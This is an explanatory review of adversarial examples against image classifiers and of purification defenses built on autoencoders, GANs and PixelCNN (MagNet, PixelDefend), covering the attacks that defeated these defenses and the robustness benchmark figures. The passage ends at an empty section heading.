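# Cleaning adversarial images with GANs, autoencoders and energy-based models before classification

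## Background: adversarial examples and the idea of cleaning the input

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In the standard illustration, an altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda to people, but the network classifies it as a gibbon. Input purification is a family of defenses that try to remove the attacker's change before classification. A second model, which has learned what normal images look like, moves the input towards a normal image. Since 2017, researchers have built purifiers from several kinds of generative models. Most looked strong in their designers' tests but much weaker once attackers took the purifier into account.

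*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ways to measure how much an attack changes an image. The ℓ0 distance counts the altered pixels. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the difference between the two images, and it stays small when many pixels change by a little. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many change. Evaluators choose a norm and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, the usual choice is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets every colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, move up or down by up to 8. Because no norm matches human vision exactly, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes a human annotator in its definition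 of an adversarial example. The classifier's label has to change while the annotator's stays the same.

Natural accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a defended classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. This second figure is only an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it. Proving a lower bound is possible in principle, but Carlini and Wagner note that it is much harder.

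Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose the score is w·x, a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the score moves by about 96 times m, even though each value changes by only about 3% of its range. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

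### How attacks find the perturbation

A classifier's loss L(x, y) is a number that grows as the output moves away from the true label y. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains the network, also gives the gradient of this loss with respect to every pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses that gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Each pixel value moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This change made the classifier label the panda image a gibbon with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

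Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a multi-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is a small step size and Π returns the image to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Their hardest CIFAR-10 test took 20 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, from a random starting point. Although the loss has many local maxima, the starting point made little difference to the final loss. They restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found the final losses tightly clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

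That conjecture assumes useful gradients, which purifiers often disrupt. Two tools for handling this problem recur in the literature. BPDA replaces the defense with a function that is easier to differentiate when computing gradients, and EOT averages over the defense's randomness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used these tools against several defenses in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

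The attack of Carlini and Wagner turns the problem round. Where PGD fixes the budget and raises the loss, theirs looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label t. In its ℓ2 form it minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The Z values are the logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The function f falls as the score of class t rises relative to the others, and it stops falling once t leads by κ. The constant c sets the weight of changing the classification against keeping δ small, and a binary search finds the smallest c that works. Raising κ makes the misclassification more confident, which requires a larger perturbation but makes the attack transfer better to other networks. The attacks were first used against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs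 of a first. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the classifier and the defense, including all weights. If the defense is randomized, Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the distribution but not the individual draws. The glossary of *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one who can only observe the model's outputs. This attacker can still train a substitute network, create adversarial examples that fool it, and submit them to the real target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer between networks that perform the same task.

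Grey-box attackers fall between white-box and black-box attackers, but papers define these terms differently. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes a grey-box attacker who knows the classifier's weights and knows that a purifier guards it, but doesn't know the purifier's parameters. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), which proposed the purifier, assumes that even a "black-box" attacker knows the classifier completely. A good black-box score may therefore show only that the purifier withstood attacks designed against the classifier alone.

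Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the attacker's access to the network. Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD against a single CIFAR-10 network in three ways. Accuracy was 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when the examples were made on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they were made on a copy trained only on natural images, compared with 87.3% on unattacked images. To learn whether a defense has removed adversarial examples or only made them harder to find, researchers need the white-box figure. Getting it usually also requires an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defense exists to target that specific defense.

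### The defended classifier and its two assumptions

A purifier T takes an image x and returns a cleaned one, which the classifier f then labels, so the defended classifier is f(T(x)). T should change almost nothing on normal images, so that T(x) ≈ x, or natural accuracy suffers. Meng and Chen stress that this approach is practical because the classifier stays as it is, one purifier can serve many classifiers, and training the purifier requires no adversarial examples, so it isn't tied to a particular attack. They also concede that a white-box attacker can treat f(T(x)) as one larger network and attack that.

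Purification rests on two assumptions. The first is that adversarial images lie outside the regions where natural images are common. Meng and Chen start from what they call speculation among researchers that the data for a task lie on a manifold, a set of much lower dimension than the space of all possible images. They infer that adversarial examples are off this manifold with high probability. A probabilistic version replaces the manifold with a probability density and places adversarial images where the density is low. Goodfellow and colleagues had already written that classifiers work on naturally occurring data and fail at points of low probability. Wiyatno and colleagues compare the effect to optical illusions, which exploit inputs the eye does not normally receive.

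The first assumption is plausible for a simple geometric reason. If the manifold has 50 dimensions within the 784-dimensional pixel space of a handwritten digit, a small random shift has on average only 50/784 of its squared length, about 6%, along the manifold, and the rest points away from it. But attackers don't choose directions at random, so this argument doesn't rule out an attacker finding a shift along the manifold.

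The second assumption is that moving the image back restores the label. Suppose the original x lies on the manifold, the attacker moves it by at most ε, and an ideal purifier projects the altered image to the nearest point on the manifold. That point is at most ε from the altered image, because x itself is that close, so it is within 2ε of x. The label is therefore restored if f is right at every manifold point within 2ε of x. This is a far weaker condition than f being right everywhere in the ε-ball. Real purifiers only approximate the projection, and each kind of generative model approximates it differently.

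An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input to its output, usually through a narrow middle layer that forces it to find a compact description of its training data. For the 784-pixel digits, that description might be 10 or 50 numbers long, as in the survey *Security Matters* (2018). *Security Matters* also warns that an input the autoencoder reproduces well is not necessarily close to the manifold.

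A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks in competition. A generator turns a short list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator learns to tell its images from real ones. After training, the set of images that the generator can produce stands in for the data manifold. (The "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest and has nothing to do with adversarial examples.)

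An energy-based model assigns each image a number called its energy. Images with lower energy are more probable, with p(x) proportional to exp(−E(x)). A purifier can then adjust an image to lower its energy, commonly with Langevin dynamics, which also adds fresh random noise at every step.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an "image" has two values, x₁ and x₂, and all real data lie on the line x₂ = 0. The classifier computes the score x₁ + 10·x₂ and predicts the class from its sign. Because x₂ is always zero on real data, its large weight does no harm there, and ordinary training doesn't penalize it.

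The point (1, 0) has score +1. If an attacker moves it to (1, −0.2), the score becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the label flips, even though the move is only a fifth of the point's distance from the class border along the line. Exact projection sets x₂ back to zero, which returns the point to (1, 0) and restores the label.

An imperfect projector might leave 60% of the off-line shift in place. The cleaned point is then (1, −0.12), its score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the label is still wrong. To correct the label in this example, the purifier has to remove more than half of the perturbation.

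A projector can do the same damage if it always lands on the line but shifts points along it, sending (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + 6·x₂, 0). It leaves real data unchanged but sends the attacked point to (−0.2, 0), which again scores −0.2. Both faulty projectors turn the defended classifier into the same function, x₁ + 6·x₂. Inspecting the cleaned images would reveal only the first fault, because the second projector always outputs normal points.

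A white-box attacker differentiates that combined function and shifts both coordinates in the direction that lowers the score. Without a defense, shifting each coordinate of (1, 0) by ε gives a score of 1 − 11ε, so the label flips once ε exceeds about 0.09. With either faulty projector, the score is 1 − 7ε and the attacker needs an ε of about 0.14. With exact projection, the score is 1 − ε and the attacker needs an ε above 1. The faulty projectors therefore help, but far less than their success in moving points towards the line would suggest.

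Projecting a point onto the line does not remove shifts along the line. For example, moving a point from (0.1, 0) to (−0.1, 0) flips the classifier's label, but the projector returns the moved point unchanged because it is already on the line. If the true border between the classes is at zero, the point has changed class and the new label is correct. If the true border is at −0.15, the classifier has mislabeled normal-looking data, and no purifier can repair that mistake.

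### Adversarial training as the yardstick

The main rival to purification changes the classifier itself. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. PGD perturbs each batch of training images, and the network learns to label the perturbed versions correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained a network this way with FGSM, which cut its error on FGSM examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger perturbation budgets, FGSM-trained networks had no resistance to PGD because they had overfitted to the narrow set of images that a one-step attack produces.

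Training against PGD lowered their wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the trained network's accuracy was 45.8%. Later evaluations have roughly confirmed this modest figure. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense again and measured 47%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the method at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

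Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) hold first place on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 with a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, for which they added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. MeanSparse, which adds an operator to the same network after training, is second. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the leader, but an attack using BPDA reduced this to 73.10%. The leaderboard does not include a strong result from Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), who report 74.97% under AutoAttack for a large transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*.

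| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues (not on the leaderboard) | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Progress has slowed. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) raised a smaller network's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that robustness will level off near 90%. They estimate that people would do no better on the attacked images, because some of those images no longer show their labelled class, even though the perturbations stay within the 8/255 limit.

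Adversarial training also lowers natural accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the 98 robust models on this leaderboard and found 87.49% natural and 53.44% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50% natural accuracy. Part of that gap comes from the robust models' older architectures. Their natural accuracy is 7.59 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

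This loss motivates purification, which leaves the classifier unchanged. Purification is hard to compare directly with adversarial training because RobustBench accepts only defenses that use neither randomness nor an optimization loop when they classify, which excludes most purifiers. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) compares the two approaches on the same network architecture. The adversarially trained classifier has 87.51% natural accuracy and 63.38% robust accuracy. The purifier, which uses a diffusion model (a newer kind of image generator), has 90.07% natural accuracy and 46.84% robust accuracy.

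## MagNet: autoencoders that reject or rebuild an input

Meng and Chen designed MagNet around the distance between an adversarial image and the data manifold. Refusing to label an image is the safest response when it is far from the manifold, but a small correction may restore the right label when it is close. MagNet therefore uses autoencoders both in detectors, which reject images, and in a reformer, which rebuilds the images that the detectors accept.

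### Rejecting an image by its reconstruction error

An autoencoder ae learns to copy N clean training images by minimizing the mean squared error

(1/N) · Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − ae(xᵢ)‖²

For a new image x, the detector computes the reconstruction error E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ and rejects the image if E(x) exceeds a threshold t. The autoencoder should accurately reconstruct images that resemble its training data, so a large error suggests that x lies far from the manifold. With p = 1, each pixel's error counts in proportion to its size, while a larger p gives more weight to the biggest errors. Meng and Chen used p = 1 and p = 2.

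The defender sets t using only clean images, by deciding how many of them the detector may wrongly reject. On MNIST, a benchmark of 28×28 greyscale handwritten digits, Meng and Chen held out 5,000 clean images and allowed each detector to reject at most 0.1% of them, or five images. Suppose the six largest errors among the 5,000 are 0.061, 0.055, 0.052, 0.049, 0.047 and 0.043. Setting t = 0.043 rejects exactly five images. The detector will then reject an attacked image with an error of 0.045 but accept one with an error of 0.042. This procedure limits how many of the held-out clean images the detector rejects, but it doesn't guarantee how many attacked images the detector will catch.

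### Rejecting an image by the classifier's change of mind

Some adversarial images have small reconstruction errors. For these, Meng and Chen compare the classifier's output probabilities on the image, P = f(x), with those on its reconstruction, Q = f(ae(x)). On a clean image the two should be nearly equal. On an adversarial image they may differ widely even when x and ae(x) look alike, because the reconstruction disturbs a carefully tuned perturbation. The detector measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence

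JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P ‖ M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

and rejects the image if the result is above a threshold, again set on clean images.

When a classifier is very confident, the divergence between its probabilities for an image and for the reconstruction can be tiny even if the logits differ widely. Suppose there are two classes, with logits (20, 0) on the image and (10, 0) on its reconstruction. The gap between the logits has halved, but both pairs give the first class a probability above 0.9999, so the divergence is only about 0.000016. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. With T = 10, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, and the divergence rises to about 0.018. Low temperatures worked better against adversarial images that the classifier mislabeled with low confidence, and high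 temperatures worked better against those it mislabeled with high confidence, so the CIFAR-10 version uses two of these detectors, with T = 10 and T = 40.

### Rebuilding the images that pass

If no detector rejects the image, the reformer passes it through an autoencoder and the classifier f labels the output, giving f(ae(x)). Meng and Chen considered adding random noise instead, but noise moves both clean and adversarial images in arbitrary directions, whereas an autoencoder should leave clean images almost unchanged.

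The networks were tiny. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder had three convolutional layers and no pooling, and its hidden layers held three values per pixel, as many as the colour image itself. It therefore had no narrow middle layer. The main thing that kept it from learning to copy every input exactly was the weak Gaussian noise that Meng and Chen added to its inputs during training. (Later work showed how to obtain mathematical guarantees from denoisers of this general kind.)

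### The original results

Meng and Chen first tested MagNet on adversarial images made to fool the classifier without accounting for the defense. They counted MagNet as successful on an image if its detectors rejected the image or the classifier labeled the reconstruction correctly.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy without MagNet | 99.4% | 90.6% |
| Natural accuracy with MagNet | 99.1% | 86.8% |
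| Carlini–Wagner attack, ℓ2 | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, ℓ∞ | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, ℓ0 | 92.0% | 77.5% |

Without MagNet, all three attacks reduced accuracy to zero. The 93.7% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the natural accuracy partly because rejecting an attacked image counts as a success, while rejecting a clean one counts as an error. These figures are therefore not comparable with robust accuracies for classifiers that must label every image.

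Some of the other tests were easy. Even the unprotected classifier kept more than 91% accuracy against the FGSM attacks on MNIST, which used ε = 0.005 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) later tested their own version of MagNet with ε = 0.3. Its accuracy on MNIST was between 46% and 76% against FGSM examples made on a substitute network.

Meng and Chen also noticed that MagNet is weaker at intermediate values of κ, the confidence setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Raising κ enlarges the perturbation, so the reformer corrects fewer images and the detectors catch more, and in the middle of the range neither is fully effective. They still measured more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 there, but *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (Hsu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports a much deeper dip, with 80.1% at κ =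 0, 48.0% at κ = 20 and 97.3% at κ = 80.

### Hiding the autoencoder

Meng and Chen ran the Carlini–Wagner attack through the reformer in a white-box test, and every adversarial example succeeded. They proposed defending instead against grey-box attackers, who know everything except the autoencoder's weights. The idea came from cryptography, where the cipher can be public as long as the key stays secret. MagNet would keep a collection of autoencoders and pick one at random for each session or even each image.

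This works only if an example that fools one autoencoder usually fails on the others. To make the n autoencoders differ, Meng and Chen trained them together with the loss

Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α · Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), (1/n) Σⱼ aeⱼ(x))

The first sum rewards accurate copies, and the second rewards copies that differ from the group's average. MagNet trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10 separately for three epochs, then for ten more with this loss, using α = 0.2.

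Adversarial examples made against one of the eight autoencoders cut accuracy to about 0% with that autoencoder but left it above 90% with each of the other seven. When MagNet picked an autoencoder at random, accuracy was 80% to 82%. This is almost exactly 7/8 of 92.5%, so the defense failed when it picked the autoencoder the attacker had targeted and worked otherwise.

That test assumed an attacker who prepares for a single autoencoder, because the published attack handled only one network. Meng and Chen removed the detectors for the same reason. They then used κ = 0, the setting whose examples transfer worst between networks, because high-confidence examples would have been an unfair test without detectors. The test did not show whether one perturbation could fool all the autoencoders at once.

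### An attack that needed no secret weights

Carlini and Wagner answered that question within months, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender would use, and looked for a perturbation that worked on all 32. With reformers Rⱼ, detector scores Dⱼ and detector thresholds τⱼ, the attack minimizes

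‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ ) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

The term with weight c is the Carlini–Wagner loss, here computed on the logits Z of each reformed image and summed over the reformers. The term with weight d penalizes the image for every detector that would reject it and is zero when all of them accept it. A binary search sets c and d together.

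Carlini and Wagner allowed for differences between their autoencoders and the defender's by setting their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, compared with 0.1% for the defender's, and by using κ = 1. They then tested the finished examples on a defense whose weights they had not used in the attack.

| | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defense | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST, MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
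| CIFAR-10, no defense | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet forced the attacker to make perturbations 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. The attacks were also targeted, so each had to produce a specific wrong label, chosen at random. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders, κ or the thresholds, and they expected tuning to reduce the distortion further.

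Autoencoders with the same design and training data share weaknesses, so an attacker who can train similar ones doesn't need to know which one the defender will pick. The cryptographic analogy fails because knowing one cipher key reveals nothing about another.

### An attack that didn't know about MagNet

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, showed that the attacker does not even need to know that MagNet is there. They used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

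c · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β · ‖x′ − x‖₁

After each gradient step, the attack resets each pixel to its original value if that pixel's total change is at most β, and otherwise shrinks the change by β. This concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

Lu and colleagues made the examples against the unprotected classifier and then submitted them to MagNet. On MNIST about 90% of the EAD examples got through, compared with 10% for the plain ℓ2 attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were about 80% and 52%. The perturbations in the successful EAD examples were larger in ℓ2 norm, by a factor of about 1.9 on MNIST and 6 on CIFAR-10, so their form may not explain the whole difference. All these figures come from versions of MagNet that Lu and colleagues trained themselves. They could not reproduce Meng and Chen's original results, although Meng helped them with the training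 procedure.

They also tried to strengthen the defense. Adding divergence detectors and widening the autoencoders from 3 to 256 filters cut EAD's best success rate on MNIST to 66.3%. On CIFAR-10, where MagNet already had the divergence detectors, widening alone raised the attack's best success rate from 79.8% to 93.7%. Hsu and colleagues added a detector that estimates the mutual information between the classifier's outputs before and after reconstruction. It improved MagNet's accuracy under EAD by up to 32 percentage points on MNIST but by no more than 3 points on CIFAR-10, where their image generator was much worse.

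### Why one forward pass gives little protection

An attacker with full knowledge does not need to transfer adversarial examples from another model. Samangouei and colleagues ran white-box attacks on their version of MagNet with four MNIST classifiers. Its accuracy was between 8% and 19% under FGSM with ε = 0.3, and between 2% and 4% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. For three of the four classifiers, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was lower with MagNet than with no defense. When the task was to tell men from women in celebrity photographs, MagNet's accuracy was about 10% under every attack, compared with about 50% for guessing.

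Such attacks are easy to run because the reformer is an ordinary differentiable network. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

∇ₓL(f(ae(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = ae(x)

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the autoencoder's output pixels with respect to its input pixels. Backpropagation computes the product automatically, at the cost of a few extra layers. Samangouei and colleagues contrast this with their own purifier, which searches for a matching image in many small steps and so gives the attacker a much longer computation to differentiate.

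Easily computed gradients explain why attackers find adversarial examples quickly, but not why the examples still exist after purification. A small perturbation δ reaches the classifier as roughly J(x)·δ, where J(x) is the reformer's Jacobian, so the reformer helps only as much as it shrinks perturbations in directions that mislead the classifier. Training on clean images doesn't require it to shrink them. Adding random noise during training encourages some shrinking, but an attacker can look for directions that still mislead the classifier.

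Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, which, like MagNet, cleans an image in one forward pass but is trained as part of a GAN. They ran their standard attack through it and succeeded on every image. Cleaning the adversarial images moved them further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

In *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020) argue that the training loss is at fault, because an autoencoder that learns to copy pixels faithfully will also copy the perturbation. They instead trained an autoencoder to preserve the classifier's output probabilities, without requiring the reconstruction to resemble the input. On CIFAR-10, against Carlini–Wagner examples made without knowledge of the defense, this raised the classifier's accuracy to 80.5%, compared with 16.5% for an autoencoder trained to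 copy pixels.

The low figure probably has another cause, though, because the pixel-trained autoencoder scored about 16% under every attack tested, whatever its type or strength. If the perturbation were surviving reconstruction, accuracy should have varied more. More likely, compressing each image into 40 numbers left reconstructions too poor for the classifier to recognize. MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder, which had no such bottleneck, preserved natural accuracy fairly well but could also preserve much of a perturbation. The new loss avoided this trade-off only against attackers who ignored the defense. White-box attacks reduced the accuracy of the corrected predictions to almost 0%.

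Vacanti and Van Looveren found some hope in how badly these white-box examples transferred. Replacing the autoencoder with a copy from earlier in training brought accuracy back to between 68% and 74%. But the attacker had prepared for only one autoencoder, as in Meng and Chen's test.

### Reconstruction-error detectors since MagNet

A detector that computes a differentiable score gives the attacker one more quantity to optimize. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already defeated ten detection methods by writing a new loss function for each. Vacanti and Van Looveren report that their method still detected white-box examples on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.77 under the two strongest attacks. (The AUC is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) But those attacks aimed only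 to change the label, so the result doesn't show how well the method detects attacks that also try to lower its score.

The most interesting improvement made the reconstruction depend on the predicted class. If an attacker makes a network classify a 7 as a 3, a reconstruction built from the network's features for "3" should look like a 3 and differ visibly from the input. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) introduced the idea for capsule networks, which keep a separate group of features for each class. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) tested it more thoroughly. With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, the method detected every successful PGD example on MNIST.

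They then built an attack that alternates between a step that changes the label and a step that lowers the reconstruction error. Against the capsule network on MNIST, 34% to 38% of attempts both changed the label and escaped detection. On photographs of house numbers the share was 79% to 98%, and against an ordinary network without class-specific reconstruction it exceeded 99%. The capsule network did have one advantage, which was that many of the examples that fooled it had come to look like the target class, so a person might have given them the same label. The perturbation budget on the house numbers was 25/255, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, which left room for visible changes.

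Some detectors of AI-generated images have the same weakness. They rely on an image generator's own autoencoder reconstructing the generator's images unusually well, and classify an image as fake when the reconstruction error is low. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, perturbed fake images to raise that error. Perturbations of only 3/255 or 4/255 reduced the AUC of three detectors to 0.5 or less. As with MagNet, adversarial examples made on one autoencoder also worked against others.

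*DEFUSE* (2026) describes a detector for images with a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a tampered network misbehave. The detector compares the content of an image with that of its reconstruction. A PGD attack that made the two more similar lowered the AUC to 0.78, and adding Gaussian noise to the attacked images raised it to 0.90. The attack did not use EOT, which would have averaged over that noise.

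Reconstruction error is more promising where the attacker can change only part of the input. *AutoDetect* (2025) detects adversarial patches, which heavily alter one area of a photograph, by computing the error for each area and testing the largest. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to network traffic encoded as images. Its detector measures the share of the total error in the columns that record the timing between packets, because the attack it defends against changes only those columns. An attacker who could also change other columns would spread the error out and lower that share.

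## PixelDefend: raising pixel likelihood, and the attack that broke it

MagNet tests whether an image is normal by how well an autoencoder reconstructs it. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) used an explicit probability instead. They hypothesized that adversarial examples mostly lie where the distribution of training images has low probability, which is purification's first assumption in probabilistic form. They compared a classifier's failure on such examples to the failure of a network trained on MNIST digits and tested on photographs of house numbers. If the hypothesis holds, a model of image probability can detect an adversarial image, and a search for a more probable image nearby can repair it.

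### Giving every image a probability

PixelCNN, the generative model behind PixelDefend, predicts an image one colour value at a time, row by row. It relies on the fact that any joint probability can be split into a product of conditional ones:

p(X) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

For each position, the network takes in all the earlier values and outputs a probability for each possible value from 0 to 255. The model's probability for a whole CIFAR-10 image is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the image's 3,072 values.

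That product is far too small to be readable, so researchers convert it to bits per dimension (BPD):

BPD(X) = −log₂ p(X) / (number of colour values)

A lower BPD means a more probable image. A model that treated all 256 values as equally likely would score 8, and CIFAR-10 test images averaged about 3.0 under Song and colleagues' PixelCNN. Even a rise of 0.1 BPD makes a CIFAR-10 image about 2³⁰⁷ times less probable.

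To detect attacks, Song and colleagues ranked a new image X′ among the N training images and computed a p-value:

p = (1 + number of training images with p(Xᵢ) ≤ p(X′)) / (N + 1)

Suppose 499 of the 50,000 training images are no more probable than X′. Then p = 500/50,001, or about 0.01. If X′ came from the same distribution as the training images, every rank would be equally likely, so rejecting images with p ≤ 0.01 should reject about 1% of normal ones. Clean test images did have p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values of attacked images were clearly not spread this way, especially under attacks that make large changes, such as FGSM.

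An image can fail the test only by being too improbable. Song and colleagues noted in their conclusion that PixelCNN easily detects perturbations that lower an image's probability but not those that raise it.

Their results with random noise also complicate the hypothesis. Noise of up to 8 per colour value pushed 9,874 of 10,000 test images above 4.5 BPD, a level that only 175 clean ones exceeded. Yet the classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%. Song and colleagues attributed this tolerance to the network's design rather than the data. To show this, they constructed a classifier that guesses at random on images above 4.5 BPD, which would score about 90.6% on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. Their example shows that a classifier can be accurate on clean images without tolerating noise. But it doesn't explain why real networks cope with random noise and fail on adversarial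 perturbations when both are very improbable, so low probability can't be the whole cause.

### Searching for a more probable image

PixelDefend looks for the most probable image X* within a fixed distance of the input X:

maximize p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues set the limit ε_defend to 16, twice the standard attack budget. A smaller limit might leave too much of the perturbation in place, and a larger one might change what the image shows. With no limit, every input would turn into the single most probable image.

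Each of the image's 3,072 values has up to 33 choices, which makes too many combinations to search. So PixelDefend makes one greedy pass through the image in PixelCNN's order. At each position it computes the probability of each of the 256 possible values, given the values it has already purified, and picks the most probable one within 16 of the input value.

Suppose a red value in the attacked image is 130, and PixelDefend may choose anything from 114 to 146. PixelCNN gives its highest probability, 0.06, to 109, which is out of range. The most likely value within the range is 118, with probability 0.04, compared with 0.01 for 130. PixelDefend therefore writes 118, which makes this factor of the image's likelihood four times larger. If the clean value was 122, the error shrinks from 8 to 4. PixelCNN then uses 118 instead of 130 to predict the next value, so each repair also improves the context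 for later ones.

A greedy pass can miss the most likely image. In an example with two values, the first can be a (probability 0.6) or b (probability 0.4). The most likely second value has probability 0.3 after a and 0.9 after b. The greedy pass picks a and ends with a joint probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while picking b would have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Song and colleagues had first tried L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based optimizer for problems with bounds on each variable. They ran it on ten attacked images from 100 random starting points each, and most runs failed to make the image more probable. They blamed PixelCNN's rugged gradient landscape. However, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, found that gradient descent worked once the model described each pixel value with smooth curves instead of 256 separate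 probabilities. A likely reason is that looking up one of 256 separate probabilities provides no gradient, so the overall gradient reflects only how a value affects later predictions, not how probable the value itself is.

The greedy method raised the probability of attacked images, though not to the level of clean ones. It processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card. The idea has long outlasted this algorithm, and *NAPPure* (2025) still describes typical purification as raising an image's likelihood under a generative model, which is now usually a diffusion model.

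### The claimed gains

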